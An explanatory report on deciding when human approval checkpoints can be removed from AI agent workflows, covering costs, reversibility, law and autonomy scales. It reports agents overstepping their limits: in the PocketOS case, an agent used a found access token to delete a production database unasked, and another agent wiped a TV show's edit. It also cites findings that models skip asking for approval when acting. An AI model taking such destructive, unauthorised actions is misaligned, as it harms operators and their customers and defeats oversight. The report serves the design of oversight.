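# Deciding when human approval checkpoints can be removed from AI agent workflows

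## What an approval checkpoint does and what removing one involves

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. An approval checkpoint is a point where the agent must stop until a person allows or refuses the action it proposes. People who use agents often set such checkpoints. In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 63% reported requiring approval or warnings before risky actions (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

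At an approval checkpoint, the agent waits while someone reads each request, and reviewers sometimes refuse harmless actions. Once an agent has worked for months without trouble, its owner has a good reason to remove the checkpoint. But it is hard to tell whether there was no trouble because the agent was reliable, because the reviewer was attentive, or because of luck.

### Where the agent stops

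Suppose a company asks an agent to delete customer accounts that nobody has used for seven years. The agent reads the layout of the database, works out which tables hold the accounts, writes a query that selects the unused ones, runs the deletion and reports how many rows it removed. A person could approve the plan, each action, or the finished result.

Approving the plan takes little of the reviewer's time, since one decision covers the whole job, and it is the best point to catch a misunderstanding. If the agent takes "unused" to mean "no purchase" and the company means "no login", the reviewer can see that in the plan. A wrong table name forty commands later won't appear there, so to catch it the reviewer has to see each command before it runs, which means dozens of decisions on a long job. Approving the finished result suits work that can sit harmlessly in a draft until someone accepts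 it, such as program code, but it can't prevent a mistaken deletion because the rows are already gone by then.

Even when the result is code, checking it can miss harmful actions. An agent may read a password file or run a destructive command while writing a program without leaving any trace in the program. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. These are self-reports from a volunteer sample, but a company still should not infer from its engineers' careful code review that they also read the approval requests.

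An approval checkpoint works in much the same way wherever it is placed in a workflow. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the software around the agent pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. Somebody also has to decide what triggers the checkpoint. Under a typical rule from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent stops if the estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the action costs more than a set budget.

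Software can enforce such a rule, or developers can let the agent judge when to ask, which is risky. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models the same 48 scenarios twice, once as proposed actions to judge and once as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when it was carrying out the task, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Three of the models were tested separately on explicit written rules and followed them almost perfectly, so a clear policy helps a good deal.

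A checkpoint also depends on what the agent does when the reviewer doesn't reply, since on a long job it can wait hours for an answer. If it goes ahead without one, its message only notifies the reviewer, and the action no longer needs approval. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) rules this out for software that reads financial documents. After a timeout or a failed check, the document goes to review or quarantine, never on to automatic processing.

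### What the stop supplies

People usually install a checkpoint to prevent harm. It also records who allowed what, which matters when a customer asks what happened to a missing account. And it produces information about the agent, because every approval or refusal is a judgement on the agent's work. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses these judgements in a scheme that counts consecutive approvals for one kind of action, resets the count to zero after any refusal, and lets the agent proceed alone once the count is high enough. An approval is evidence about the agent only if the reviewer read the request, so the count is less reliable when reviewers pay less attention.

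Only prevention requires stopping the agent before it acts. A log can supply the record, and checks after the fact can supply the information. Few people seem to have set up either, since only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they logged or audited agent actions. For some of the others, removing the approval request may also remove the only record they have.

### Milder steps than removal

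Removing a checkpoint means that the agent no longer waits for approval, but it doesn't specify what happens instead. For deletions, there are many options between stopping the agent before each one and having no human review any of them.

| Arrangement | In the record-clearing example | Harm it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a class in advance | A manager decides once that the agent may delete from temporary tables | None inside the class; the agent still stops outside it |
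| Notification with a chance to undo | The agent deletes and sends a message; the rows stay recoverable for two days | Lasting harm, if someone notices in time |
| Retrospective review | An engineer checks every deletion the next morning | Repeats of the same mistake |
| Sampled audit | An engineer checks a random 5% of deletions | Repeats of mistakes common enough to turn up in the sample |
| Full removal | Nobody looks until a customer complains | None |

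Companies can combine automatic rules with human approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the system checks every action against a list of forbidden actions, then a list of allowed ones, and refers it to a person only if neither list covers it. Removing a checkpoint then means adding one kind of action to the allowed list. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) also treats autonomy as a setting that an operator can adjust for each task and tool, and formal scales of autonomy levels are based on the same idea.

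### Reversibility and scope of harm

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. It did so with one call to the systems of Railway, which hosted the database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage and the loss of the backups. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gave Railway's account. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the database, which nobody had told it to do. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the programming interface the agent called ran it immediately. Railway recovered the data, explained that the backups had only looked unavailable, and added the 48-hour delay to the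 interface.

The customer needed Railway's help to undo the deletion because it had not gone through the dashboard, where the customer could have undone it alone. Reversibility is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo an action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks it first among five properties that should decide how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". The other four are the severity of the harm, the time available to decide, the existence of an independent check, and exposure to attackers. The harm can still be large after an action is undone. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers lost more than a day. An undo window is also useless if nobody notices the mistake before it closes, and some actions, such as emailing every customer, can't be undone. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before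 release* describes a worse outcome, in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, destroying months of work.

Models do not treat reversibility consistently enough for a company to rely on their judgment of it. In one of Pochampally's scenarios, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action either moves a file to the Trash or deletes it permanently. Across scenarios of this type, making the action irreversible reduced the rate at which models acted without asking by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of the paired scenarios also differed in other ways, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the models varied widely.

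The other property that matters most is scope of harm, or how much a single action can affect. The token in the PocketOS case gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project. A narrower token could have confined the mistake without human approval. A sandbox, which is a restricted environment, also limits harm by controlling which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. Huang and Zhou point out that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can offer a fully automatic mode because its sandbox limits the damage. Such limits also work where a checkpoint fails. An approval prompt in Railway's dashboard would not have saved the database, because the agent did not use the dashboard.

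### The net value of a checkpoint

The considerations so far fit into one sum:

**net value per action = p × s × L − c − f × d**

Here p is the share of proposed actions that are harmful, and s is the catch rate, the share of those harmful actions that the reviewer stops. L is the average loss prevented by stopping a harmful action, and c is the cost of review and delay for each proposed action. Reviewers also block some harmless actions; f is the share of all proposed actions that are false blocks of this kind, and d is the cost of each one. The checkpoint has a net benefit when the total is above zero.

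Factories have for decades used a simpler version of the formula above, which assumes a perfect catch rate and no false blocks. The statistician W. Edwards Deming advised them to inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through, and otherwise to inspect none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells his example of a television maker that spent $0.30 testing each circuit to avoid a $30 repair. Testing would have saved money only if more than one circuit in 100 was bad, but the company tested every circuit when only 15 in 100,000 were. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied related reasoning to software assistants, which would choose whether to act, ask the user or do nothing based on the expected value of each option.

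To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose one in 200 of the record-clearing agent's proposed deletions is harmful. The reviewer catches 80% of the harmful ones, and each catch saves $5,000. Review and waiting cost $4 per action. The reviewer also wrongly refuses 2% of all proposals, which costs $50 each time.

0.005 × 0.8 × $5,000 − $4 − 0.02 × $50 = $20 − $4 − $1 = **$15 per action**

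If the agent improves until only one proposed deletion in 2,000 is harmful, the benefit drops from $20 to $2 per action while the costs stay at $5, so the checkpoint loses an average of $3 per action. At these costs, the checkpoint breaks even when one proposed deletion in 800 is harmful.

Suppose instead that the agent stays the same, but after thousands of requests approval fatigue reduces the reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 8%. The checkpoint's benefit is again $2 per action, and its net loss is again $3. In both cases, the reviewer refuses about four harmful deletions and 200 harmless ones in 10,000 actions, so a company can't tell from its approval rate (the share of proposals that reviewers allow) which case it is in. But without a checkpoint, the improved agent would do about $2.50 of damage per action, and the unimproved one about $25. The company with the improved agent can therefore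 save money by removing the checkpoint, while the company with the tired reviewer needs a better reviewer.

An undo window can make prior approval not worth its cost, even if the agent and reviewer stay the same. If restoring wrongly deleted rows costs $200, then L is $200, and the benefit of prior approval falls from $20 to $0.80 per action, which is $4.20 less than the approval costs.

The formula has two weaknesses. First, L is an average, so a very rare disaster can dominate it. If review catches 80% of errors, a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 million loss adds $8 per action to the expected savings from review. That is more than the cost of review in the example, and few companies could measure a rate that low. Second, the formula treats each action as separate, so the cheapest policy is always to review everything or nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds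 a term for errors that spread through later unreviewed actions, and the cheapest policy can then be to review only some actions. In its example of a low-stakes agent, where the harm from an unreviewed action starts at a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

The formula also omits the value of the information that review produces. Deming's rule assumed that someone kept inspecting enough parts to know the supplier's process was steady, even when the rule called for no routine inspection. For an agent, a sampled audit would provide that information. Some checkpoints may never become removable. Papadakis checked Deming's rule against manufacturing cases and found several where the process did not improve enough over a long period and full inspection had to continue indefinitely.

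Much of the disagreement about checkpoints is over which of these quantities anyone can measure or change. Some people would keep human approval for consequential actions because they think L is too large and p too uncertain for a clean record to justify removing it. Others would remove approval in stages, one kind of task at a time, as a measured track record shows that p has fallen far enough. A third group would hand the decision to an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or refuses the agent's actions, because they think human reviewers catch too few bad actions and cost too much.

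## The case for keeping human approval of consequential actions

People who defend human approval usually want it only for consequential actions, such as deleting the only copy of a record, paying a supplier or rejecting a job applicant. They have four main reasons: some losses are permanent, someone has to answer for the decision, agents fail in strange ways on unfamiliar cases, and a person may know something that isn't in the logs. An agent's good track record weakens some of these reasons much more than others.

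### Losses that later savings cannot repay

The net-value formula adds up gains and losses over many actions, which suits a company that will make the same $50 mistake a thousand times. It works much less well when a single loss could close the company, because there would be no later savings to offset it.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 consequential actions a year, and one in 100,000 would destroy something the company can't survive without. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such loss is about 9.5%. A reviewer who stops 80% of the destructive actions cuts that chance to about 2%. The company would learn little about this danger from the agent's track record, since even without a reviewer, the agent would have about a 90% chance of completing all 10,000 actions without such a loss.

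The losses may also fall on people who get none of the savings. PocketOS chose to use a coding agent, but the car rental businesses that relied on its software had no say in that decision.

This argument is a good reason to protect strongly against permanent losses, but human approval is only one way to do that. An undo window is another, and it makes most deletions reversible, so the argument no longer applies to them. Waiting for approval can also cause permanent losses. An agent that freezes bank accounts during a fraud has minutes to act, and if a reviewer takes an hour to approve a freeze, the account may already be empty.

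### Someone to answer for the decision

Defenders of human approval argue that it keeps a person accountable for the decision. If a bank closes a customer's account by mistake, the manager who approved the closure can explain the decision to the customer, testify about it in court or lose a job over it. An agent can produce an explanation, but it can't pay damages or lose a licence. Defenders also argue that people think harder about a decision if they know they will have to answer for it.

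However, a company can make someone answerable without asking that person to approve each action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how PwC Singapore does this for agents that draft parts of internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for responsible use of the application but doesn't have to read every draft. A technical team handles guardrails and monitoring, and the staff who use a draft check it first.

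Requiring approval of each decision therefore needs a further argument, that people deserve to have someone consider their case before a decision changes their lives. This argument is persuasive for hiring or medical treatment but irrelevant to temporary database tables. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, has agents score and rank candidates but leaves shortlisting and final selection to recruiters. Utah's medical board objected to a state trial of AI prescription renewals. A lower error rate doesn't satisfy the argument, because it concerns consideration as well as accuracy, and neither does having a recruiter approve a ranking without reading it.

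### Unfamiliar cases and missing knowledge

A track record covers only the cases the agent has handled. Suppose the record-clearing agent correctly deletes 20,000 unused accounts, then reaches accounts from a newly acquired business whose old system never recorded logins. The agent may read every blank login date as "never logged in" and delete all the accounts, whereas an employee who saw thousands of blanks would probably ask about them. One misunderstanding can produce thousands of errors in a few minutes, so the earlier error rate is a poor guide to the size of the next failure.

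IMDA recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Software can detect that easily, but it would miss the deletion of the imported accounts if each deletion looked like the 20,000 before it. This is a good reason to require approval for a whole class of consequential actions, including those that look normal.

The reviewer may also know something that the agent can't look up. For example, the legal department may have asked in a meeting yesterday to keep certain accounts for a lawsuit. A company can test how much this matters by asking reviewers to explain each refusal and counting how many refusals relied on information the agent didn't have. If almost none did, the reviewer is only rechecking the same data, which another model might do equally well. If many did, the company can try giving the agent the missing information,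 such as a list of accounts under legal hold, though it will never be able to write down everything its employees know.

### The argument against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that the risks grow as people give up more control, and that developers should not build fully autonomous agents at all. The four researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, reviewed product descriptions and research on agents. They listed 14 values that agents could serve or harm, including safety, privacy and efficiency, then assessed how greater autonomy would affect each one.

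Their scale of autonomy has five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it picks tools and their inputs; and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Elsewhere they define full autonomy more narrowly, as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent in a sandbox is at the fifth level but arguably doesn't meet the narrower definition, so it is unclear whether they oppose a product that many developers already use.

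The scale also does not account for human approval. IMDA's scale, adapted from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), ranks agents by what the human does, from approving every action to only observing. An agent that writes its own code but needs permission for each action ranks highest on Mitchell and colleagues' scale and lowest on IMDA's.

The paper's first argument is that errors compound. A model's mistake leads it to use the wrong tool, which leads to a worse mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will finish a 50-step job without an error only about 61% of the time. But agents can test and correct their own work, and models have improved a great deal since early 2025. The paper gives no measured error rates for agents, so it doesn't show how large the problem was even then.

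One safety argument for human approval is that actions that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as when an agent reads a customer file, compresses it and uploads it. But a reviewer who approves actions one at a time may allow all three because each looks routine. The argument therefore supports having the reviewer approve the whole plan, or showing them what the agent has already done.

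Mitchell and colleagues also worry about hijacking, in which an outsider's instructions make an agent send out confidential data. At the lower four levels, developers control what code the agent can reach and can block contact with third parties, but an agent that writes its own code may open a route they didn't foresee. A sandbox can block network traffic whatever code the agent writes, which addresses the concern well for many coding jobs. It helps less when the agent has to answer customers' emails.

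The paper warns that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it, and says technology companies had so far held back from releasing agents that buy things on their own. By 2026, IMDA was listing agent commerce protocols from OpenAI, Google and Alipay. A spending limit reduces the risk of a drained account without requiring human approval, but an agent can still waste any amount up to the limit.

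They also argue that people are more likely to wrongly trust a system that is right most of the time. A reviewer who has seen an agent be right 500 times in a row has little reason to read request 501 closely, so misplaced trust is as much a problem for human approval as for autonomy.

Mitchell and colleagues answer people who want full autonomy because it could help explain human intelligence or make up for human error. They also tell supporters of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with broad human-level abilities, who hope it will help with problems such as climate change and hunger, that people should keep some control even over that system. They don't address the more ordinary objection that supervision takes time and money. They accept that accurate agents could make people more efficient as autonomy rises, which fits poorly with their finding of "no clear benefit"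 from full autonomy.

In 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. Human judgement prevented a disaster, but it relied on a second source of information, which a reviewer who reads only the agent's own summary of a request doesn't have.

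Mitchell and colleagues prefer "semi-autonomous" systems with reliable overrides and clear limits, and they want people to be able to say no. They don't ask for approval of every action, and a company could provide much of what they want with a stop button and a well-designed sandbox.

### What the law requires

Two European laws and Singapore's framework deal with human oversight, and none of them demands approval of every action.

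| Rule | What it covers | Must a person approve first? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Generally no; people must be able to override and stop the system. Remote biometric identification needs confirmation by two people | Not yet applicable |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | A person must take part in the decision, unless an exception applies | Applicable since 2018 |
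| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | At significant checkpoints | Voluntary |

The AI Act's high-risk category includes certain uses in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure. An agent that clears records isn't high-risk merely because it can do damage. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and halt them safely. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Some actions can't be reversed once they take effect, so some companies may need a checkpoint beforehand to give overseers effective control, even though the article doesn't mention one.

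The rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, is much closer to a checkpoint because nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is a weak remedy, because a reviewer with 300 requests to clear in a morning may know about the bias and still have no time to read them. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

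These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (Annex I of the Act).

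The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes closer to requiring human approval. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A lender that uses an agent to refuse loans therefore needs a human involved in each decision by default, but if an exception applies, it may need one only for applicants who object. The human involvement has to be real. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes regulators who don't accept "rubber-stamped" review.

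Singapore's framework gives the most practical advice on where to put checkpoints. It suggests them for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and actions that exceed limits set by users, such as purchases above a certain amount. Its examples of irreversible actions include permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. Taken literally, the last example would have a person approve every email from a customer service agent. But the framework also says that continuous oversight of all agent workflows is impractical at scale, so companies still have to decide which emails need approval. Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new model AI governance framework for agentic AI* notes that the framework is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents.

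### Green's objection

Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that the policies do harm. In Green's view, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring it anyway makes flawed systems look safe enough to use, and lets agencies and software companies blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

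One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The judge's discretion was the safeguard, but nobody had shown that judges could correct for the score's faults. In another, Detroit police arrested a man after facial recognition software misidentified him, and officials blamed poor investigative work. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) raises a similar concern about current US policy, where human review is becoming the default safeguard for government AI.

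The same thing can easily happen with agents. A vendor can sell an unreliable agent, add an approval prompt, and point to the customer's click after an accident. The accountability argument then counts against the checkpoint, which shifts blame to someone who had little control over the outcome. A junior employee with 20 seconds per request and no view of the database can't fairly be held responsible for much.

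Removing the prompt and keeping the agent running would leave the same flawed agent with even less supervision. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to show that it is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that any human oversight works. If they can't, they may have to give up the algorithm. Green also accepts that algorithms can make some decisions alone, which is more honest than adding a reviewer who contributes nothing.

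The objection is also weaker when the reviewer can check the answer directly, as an engineer can when confirming that a command names the right table. Green's evidence concerns government algorithms, many of which make predictions about people that a reviewer can't check, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. It therefore doesn't establish that engineers fail at the simpler task, and finding out requires measuring how often they catch bad agent actions.

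### Fewer checkpoints, with time to decide

Defenders of approval can accept most of Green's criticism and still keep their position. Their best reply is to ask for fewer approvals and review each one more carefully. A reviewer with an hour a day for 120 requests has 30 seconds for each. If only 12 of them are consequential and the reviewer sees only those, each gets five minutes, which is enough time to check the database.

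Better information also helps. IMDA advises giving reviewers short requests that state the risk, rather than long logs. It suggests letting them edit a plan as well as accept or reject it, and requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions. For the record-clearing agent, a useful request would include the number of accounts to be deleted, the agent's definition of "unused", and whether a backup exists. The reviewer should also be able to open a few of the accounts, so that the decision doesn't rest entirely on the agent's description.

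Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, shows how hard approval checkpoints are to get right. It reads files without asking and by default requests approval for riskier actions, explaining complex commands in plain language. In one of IMDA's examples, it describes a command that makes a compressed backup of a database as "a read-only operation". The command doesn't change the database, but it writes a full copy to disk, which matters a lot if the data is confidential. CodeBuddy can also make approval of a shell command permanent for a project, so one click may remove the checkpoint for every later use. Tencent partly offsets this by having CodeBuddy ask again if a later command looks suspicious.

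IMDA also recommends auditing the reviewers. Very short response times or a low rate of refusals and changes may be signs of rubber-stamping. Response times are more useful, because reviewers also refuse few requests from a good agent. But response times can mislead if reviewers leave requests open while doing something else.

The drawback of having fewer checkpoints is that someone has to decide in advance which actions are consequential. A checkpoint on planned deletions would have missed the deletion at PocketOS, which nobody had planned. Defenders of approval therefore also need tight limits on agents' access, so that an agent can't bypass the checkpoints and take a consequential action.

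### Evidence that could justify removal

Mitchell and colleagues ask for new ways to verify that agents stay within their limits and can't override human constraints. This requires evidence of what an agent is able to do, which a long record of good behaviour doesn't provide. Their paper doesn't give a number of clean runs after which a person can stop approving an agent's actions. IMDA recommends gradual rollout and continuous monitoring, but its advice on checkpoints also sets no threshold for removing one.

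The four reasons for approval suggest what evidence a reasonable defender of approval should accept for removing it. For permanent losses, the best evidence is a successful recovery test in which the company deletes real records, restores them, and confirms that the agent can't reach the backups. For unfamiliar cases, the company could give the agent strange ones, such as the accounts with blank login dates, and see whether it stops to ask. For missing knowledge, the company could use the reasons reviewers recorded for refusing approval. An ordinary track record helps with all of these only if it includes difficult cases and someone has checked the results.

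Accountability is a separate argument for human approval. Some defenders want someone to answer for the system, and a company can meet that concern by naming a person with the authority and budget to shut the agent down. Others think a person should consider each applicant or patient. No error rate, however low, would meet that concern, and some defenders wouldn't accept any operating evidence as a reason to remove approval. They should still want to know whether their reviewers read the cases.

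## The case for removing checkpoints in stages as evidence accumulates

Supporters of staged removal want a company to decide separately for each type of task, based on the agent's record on that task, and to be able to reverse the decision. An online shop might let an agent issue refunds for lost parcels without approval while a person still approves refunds for damaged goods. Hospitals do something similar with junior doctors, who may perform one procedure unsupervised long before another.

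The main advantage of removing checkpoints in stages is that a wrong decision does less damage. If a company removes every checkpoint at once and the agent turns out to be unreliable, the damage can appear anywhere. If it removes only the checkpoint for refunds under $50, it can discover the same problem with only some bad refunds as a result. It also only has to judge whether the agent handles those refunds reliably, which is much easier to measure than whether the agent is trustworthy in general.

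Removing checkpoints in stages requires deciding what counts as one type of task. Suppose an agent handles 900 refunds for lost parcels with one mistake, and 100 for damaged goods with ten mistakes. Its overall error rate is only 1.1%, but it gets one in ten damaged-goods refunds wrong. Defining task types more narrowly makes this difference visible, but leaves fewer cases of each type to learn from. An agent may never build a useful track record on a task that comes up twice a month.

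### Scales of autonomy

Giving an agent more autonomy in steps requires describing the steps. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels for underwater robots, from a person doing everything to the machine doing the whole task without direction. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE, defines six levels of driving automation, from none to full, by the role that the driver and the system are each supposed to play. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Similarly, an agent can be at a level that requires human approval even if the human approves everything without reading it.

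*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, also uses roles and is the source of the scale in Singapore's framework. It describes how the same agent, with the same model and tools, would handle one request at each of five levels. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
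|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks the user which topics to pursue. The user can comment or pause it but can't take over |
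| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password, an access key or a decision the user has reserved, such as the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its logs and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can work at level 1, and a weak one can safely work at level 5 if its task is simple enough. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes the same distinction with its own five-level scale, and predicts that most real applications will stay at the lowest three levels.

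The scale is less helpful for someone removing a checkpoint. Retrospective review, sampled audits and full removal would all be at or near level 5, although they differ greatly in how soon anyone would notice a mistake.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level of autonomy an agent may have. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment. To get one, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would then run its own private tests. A developer who later gave the agent a new tool, such as one that edits databases, would need to renew the certificate.

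One proposed way to determine an agent's level is an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a person starts approving and rejecting its actions, then gives advice if that isn't enough, and so on until the agent passes. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed to pass.

Certificates would help anyone connecting agents from different developers know which ones will stop and ask. They would be weaker evidence for removing a checkpoint. An agent that completes 95% of its tasks alone would reach level 5 at a 95% threshold, even if it wiped a database in one of the tasks it failed. The company would still have to find out what kinds of failures occur.

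### The missing rule for moving up

The main objection to these scales is that they describe the levels without specifying what evidence would justify moving an agent from one to the next. A company that knows its agent is at level 4 still doesn't know whether level 5 would be safe.

A company that needs its agent to stop and ask should test for that directly before giving it more autonomy, even when a better model arrives. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on benchmarks of capability. But an agent working alone also has to recognise when it can't do a task, and a model that scores well on solvable tasks may be bad at that. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 benchmark studies of agents that analyse maps and satellite images. In one of them, the model that did best on solvable tasks rejected only 17% of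 the unsolvable ones, while another model rejected 90%. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better at both. The three studies that tested both abilities covered only 8 to 11 models each, too few to rule out a moderate link between the two abilities.

Benchmarks can also hide inconsistency. Angelidis and colleagues want developers to repeat each task and estimate the chance that several runs in a row are all correct. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for *k* runs is the number of ways to choose *k* successes divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* runs:

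**C(c, k) / C(n, k)**

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has an accuracy of 80%. Six of the ten possible pairs of those runs contain only successes, so the chance that two runs picked at random are both correct is 60%. For three runs, it is 40%. A company whose agent will do the same job every night should care more about these figures than the 80%.

Angelidis and colleagues specify the evidence required for each of Feng and colleagues' levels, for agents that map disasters. An agent that runs a whole workflow with checkpoints needs consistent results on past disasters and must decline questions the data can't answer. An agent that prepares maps for final approval must also have agreed with human analysts during live events. By their account, no agent has formally met even the first set of requirements, because no benchmark they reviewed reports both consistency and whether agents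 decline unanswerable questions. They specify what to measure but leave the emergency services to set the passing scores.

### Promotion rules

Many developers already remove checkpoints by intuition. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that developers began by confirming every file edit and command, then switched to autonomous mode as their confidence grew. Their confidence may have been justified, but people also stop confirming actions because doing so is tedious.

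AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* bases the decision on the action instead. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk ones run with a notification, and high-risk or irreversible ones need approval. This is a sensible starting point, but it ignores the agent's track record. An agent that has handled 10,000 refunds correctly gets the same treatment as one installed yesterday. The two approaches can be combined by using an action's risk to limit how far its checkpoint can be relaxed, and the agent's track record to decide whether to relax it that far. A good record can't replace the limit, because it doesn't make a deletion easier to undo.

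*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends at least three work cycles before an agent moves from the first tier to the second, five before the third and eight before the fourth. The error rate must also stay below a limit, with no critical errors, and the team must have the capacity for the checks the new tier requires. Any team member can demote the agent without formal approval. The rule's weakness is that a cycle with ten tasks counts as much as one with a thousand. How many error-free actions a company needs before removing a checkpoint is a statistical question that depends on how rare failures are and how much damage they do.

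A company can also fool itself by adjusting the rule until the agent passes. To guard against this, *READY or Not* (2026) uses one set of cases to choose the cheapest oversight arrangement that meets the reliability limits, then tests that arrangement, unchanged, on different cases.

### The Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives one of the more exact rules for promoting an agent to greater autonomy. Weber and Taneja work at Pheo, a company whose system learns how a professional works from examples and corrections. An agent starts by only observing. For each skill, it then moves through three tiers: drafting in isolation, producing work that a person approves before it takes effect, and working alone under monitoring, with a person stepping in only for exceptions.

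Their main measure is the correction rate, ρ. They divide the agent's work into windows with equal numbers of outputs, and ρ is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. An agent moves up a tier only if all of the following are true:

- ρ is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- ρ is at or below a fixed limit.
- Enough outputs in the current window reach a minimum quality score. This applies only if the company has a validated automatic scorer.
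- A person has explicitly authorised the promotion.

The system moves a skill down automatically, without authorisation, if ρ rises above a separate limit or if the agent's inputs become too unlike familiar ones. To move the skill back up, the agent has to meet the whole rule again and get a new authorisation.

If the requirement for improvement is read strictly, an agent that never needs correcting could never be promoted, because its rate can't fall below zero. A mediocre agent can also appear to improve by luck. If its true rate stays at 4% and each window has 50 outputs, ρ will be lower than it was three windows earlier in about 40% of comparisons. The fixed limit provides most of the useful screening, and a company could probably drop the improvement requirement.

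Weber and Taneja acknowledge the more serious problem that a low correction rate, like a high approval rate, may come from an inattentive reviewer. They recommend monitoring the reviewer's engagement and periodically planting mistakes to see whether the reviewer catches them, but they don't make either a condition of promotion.

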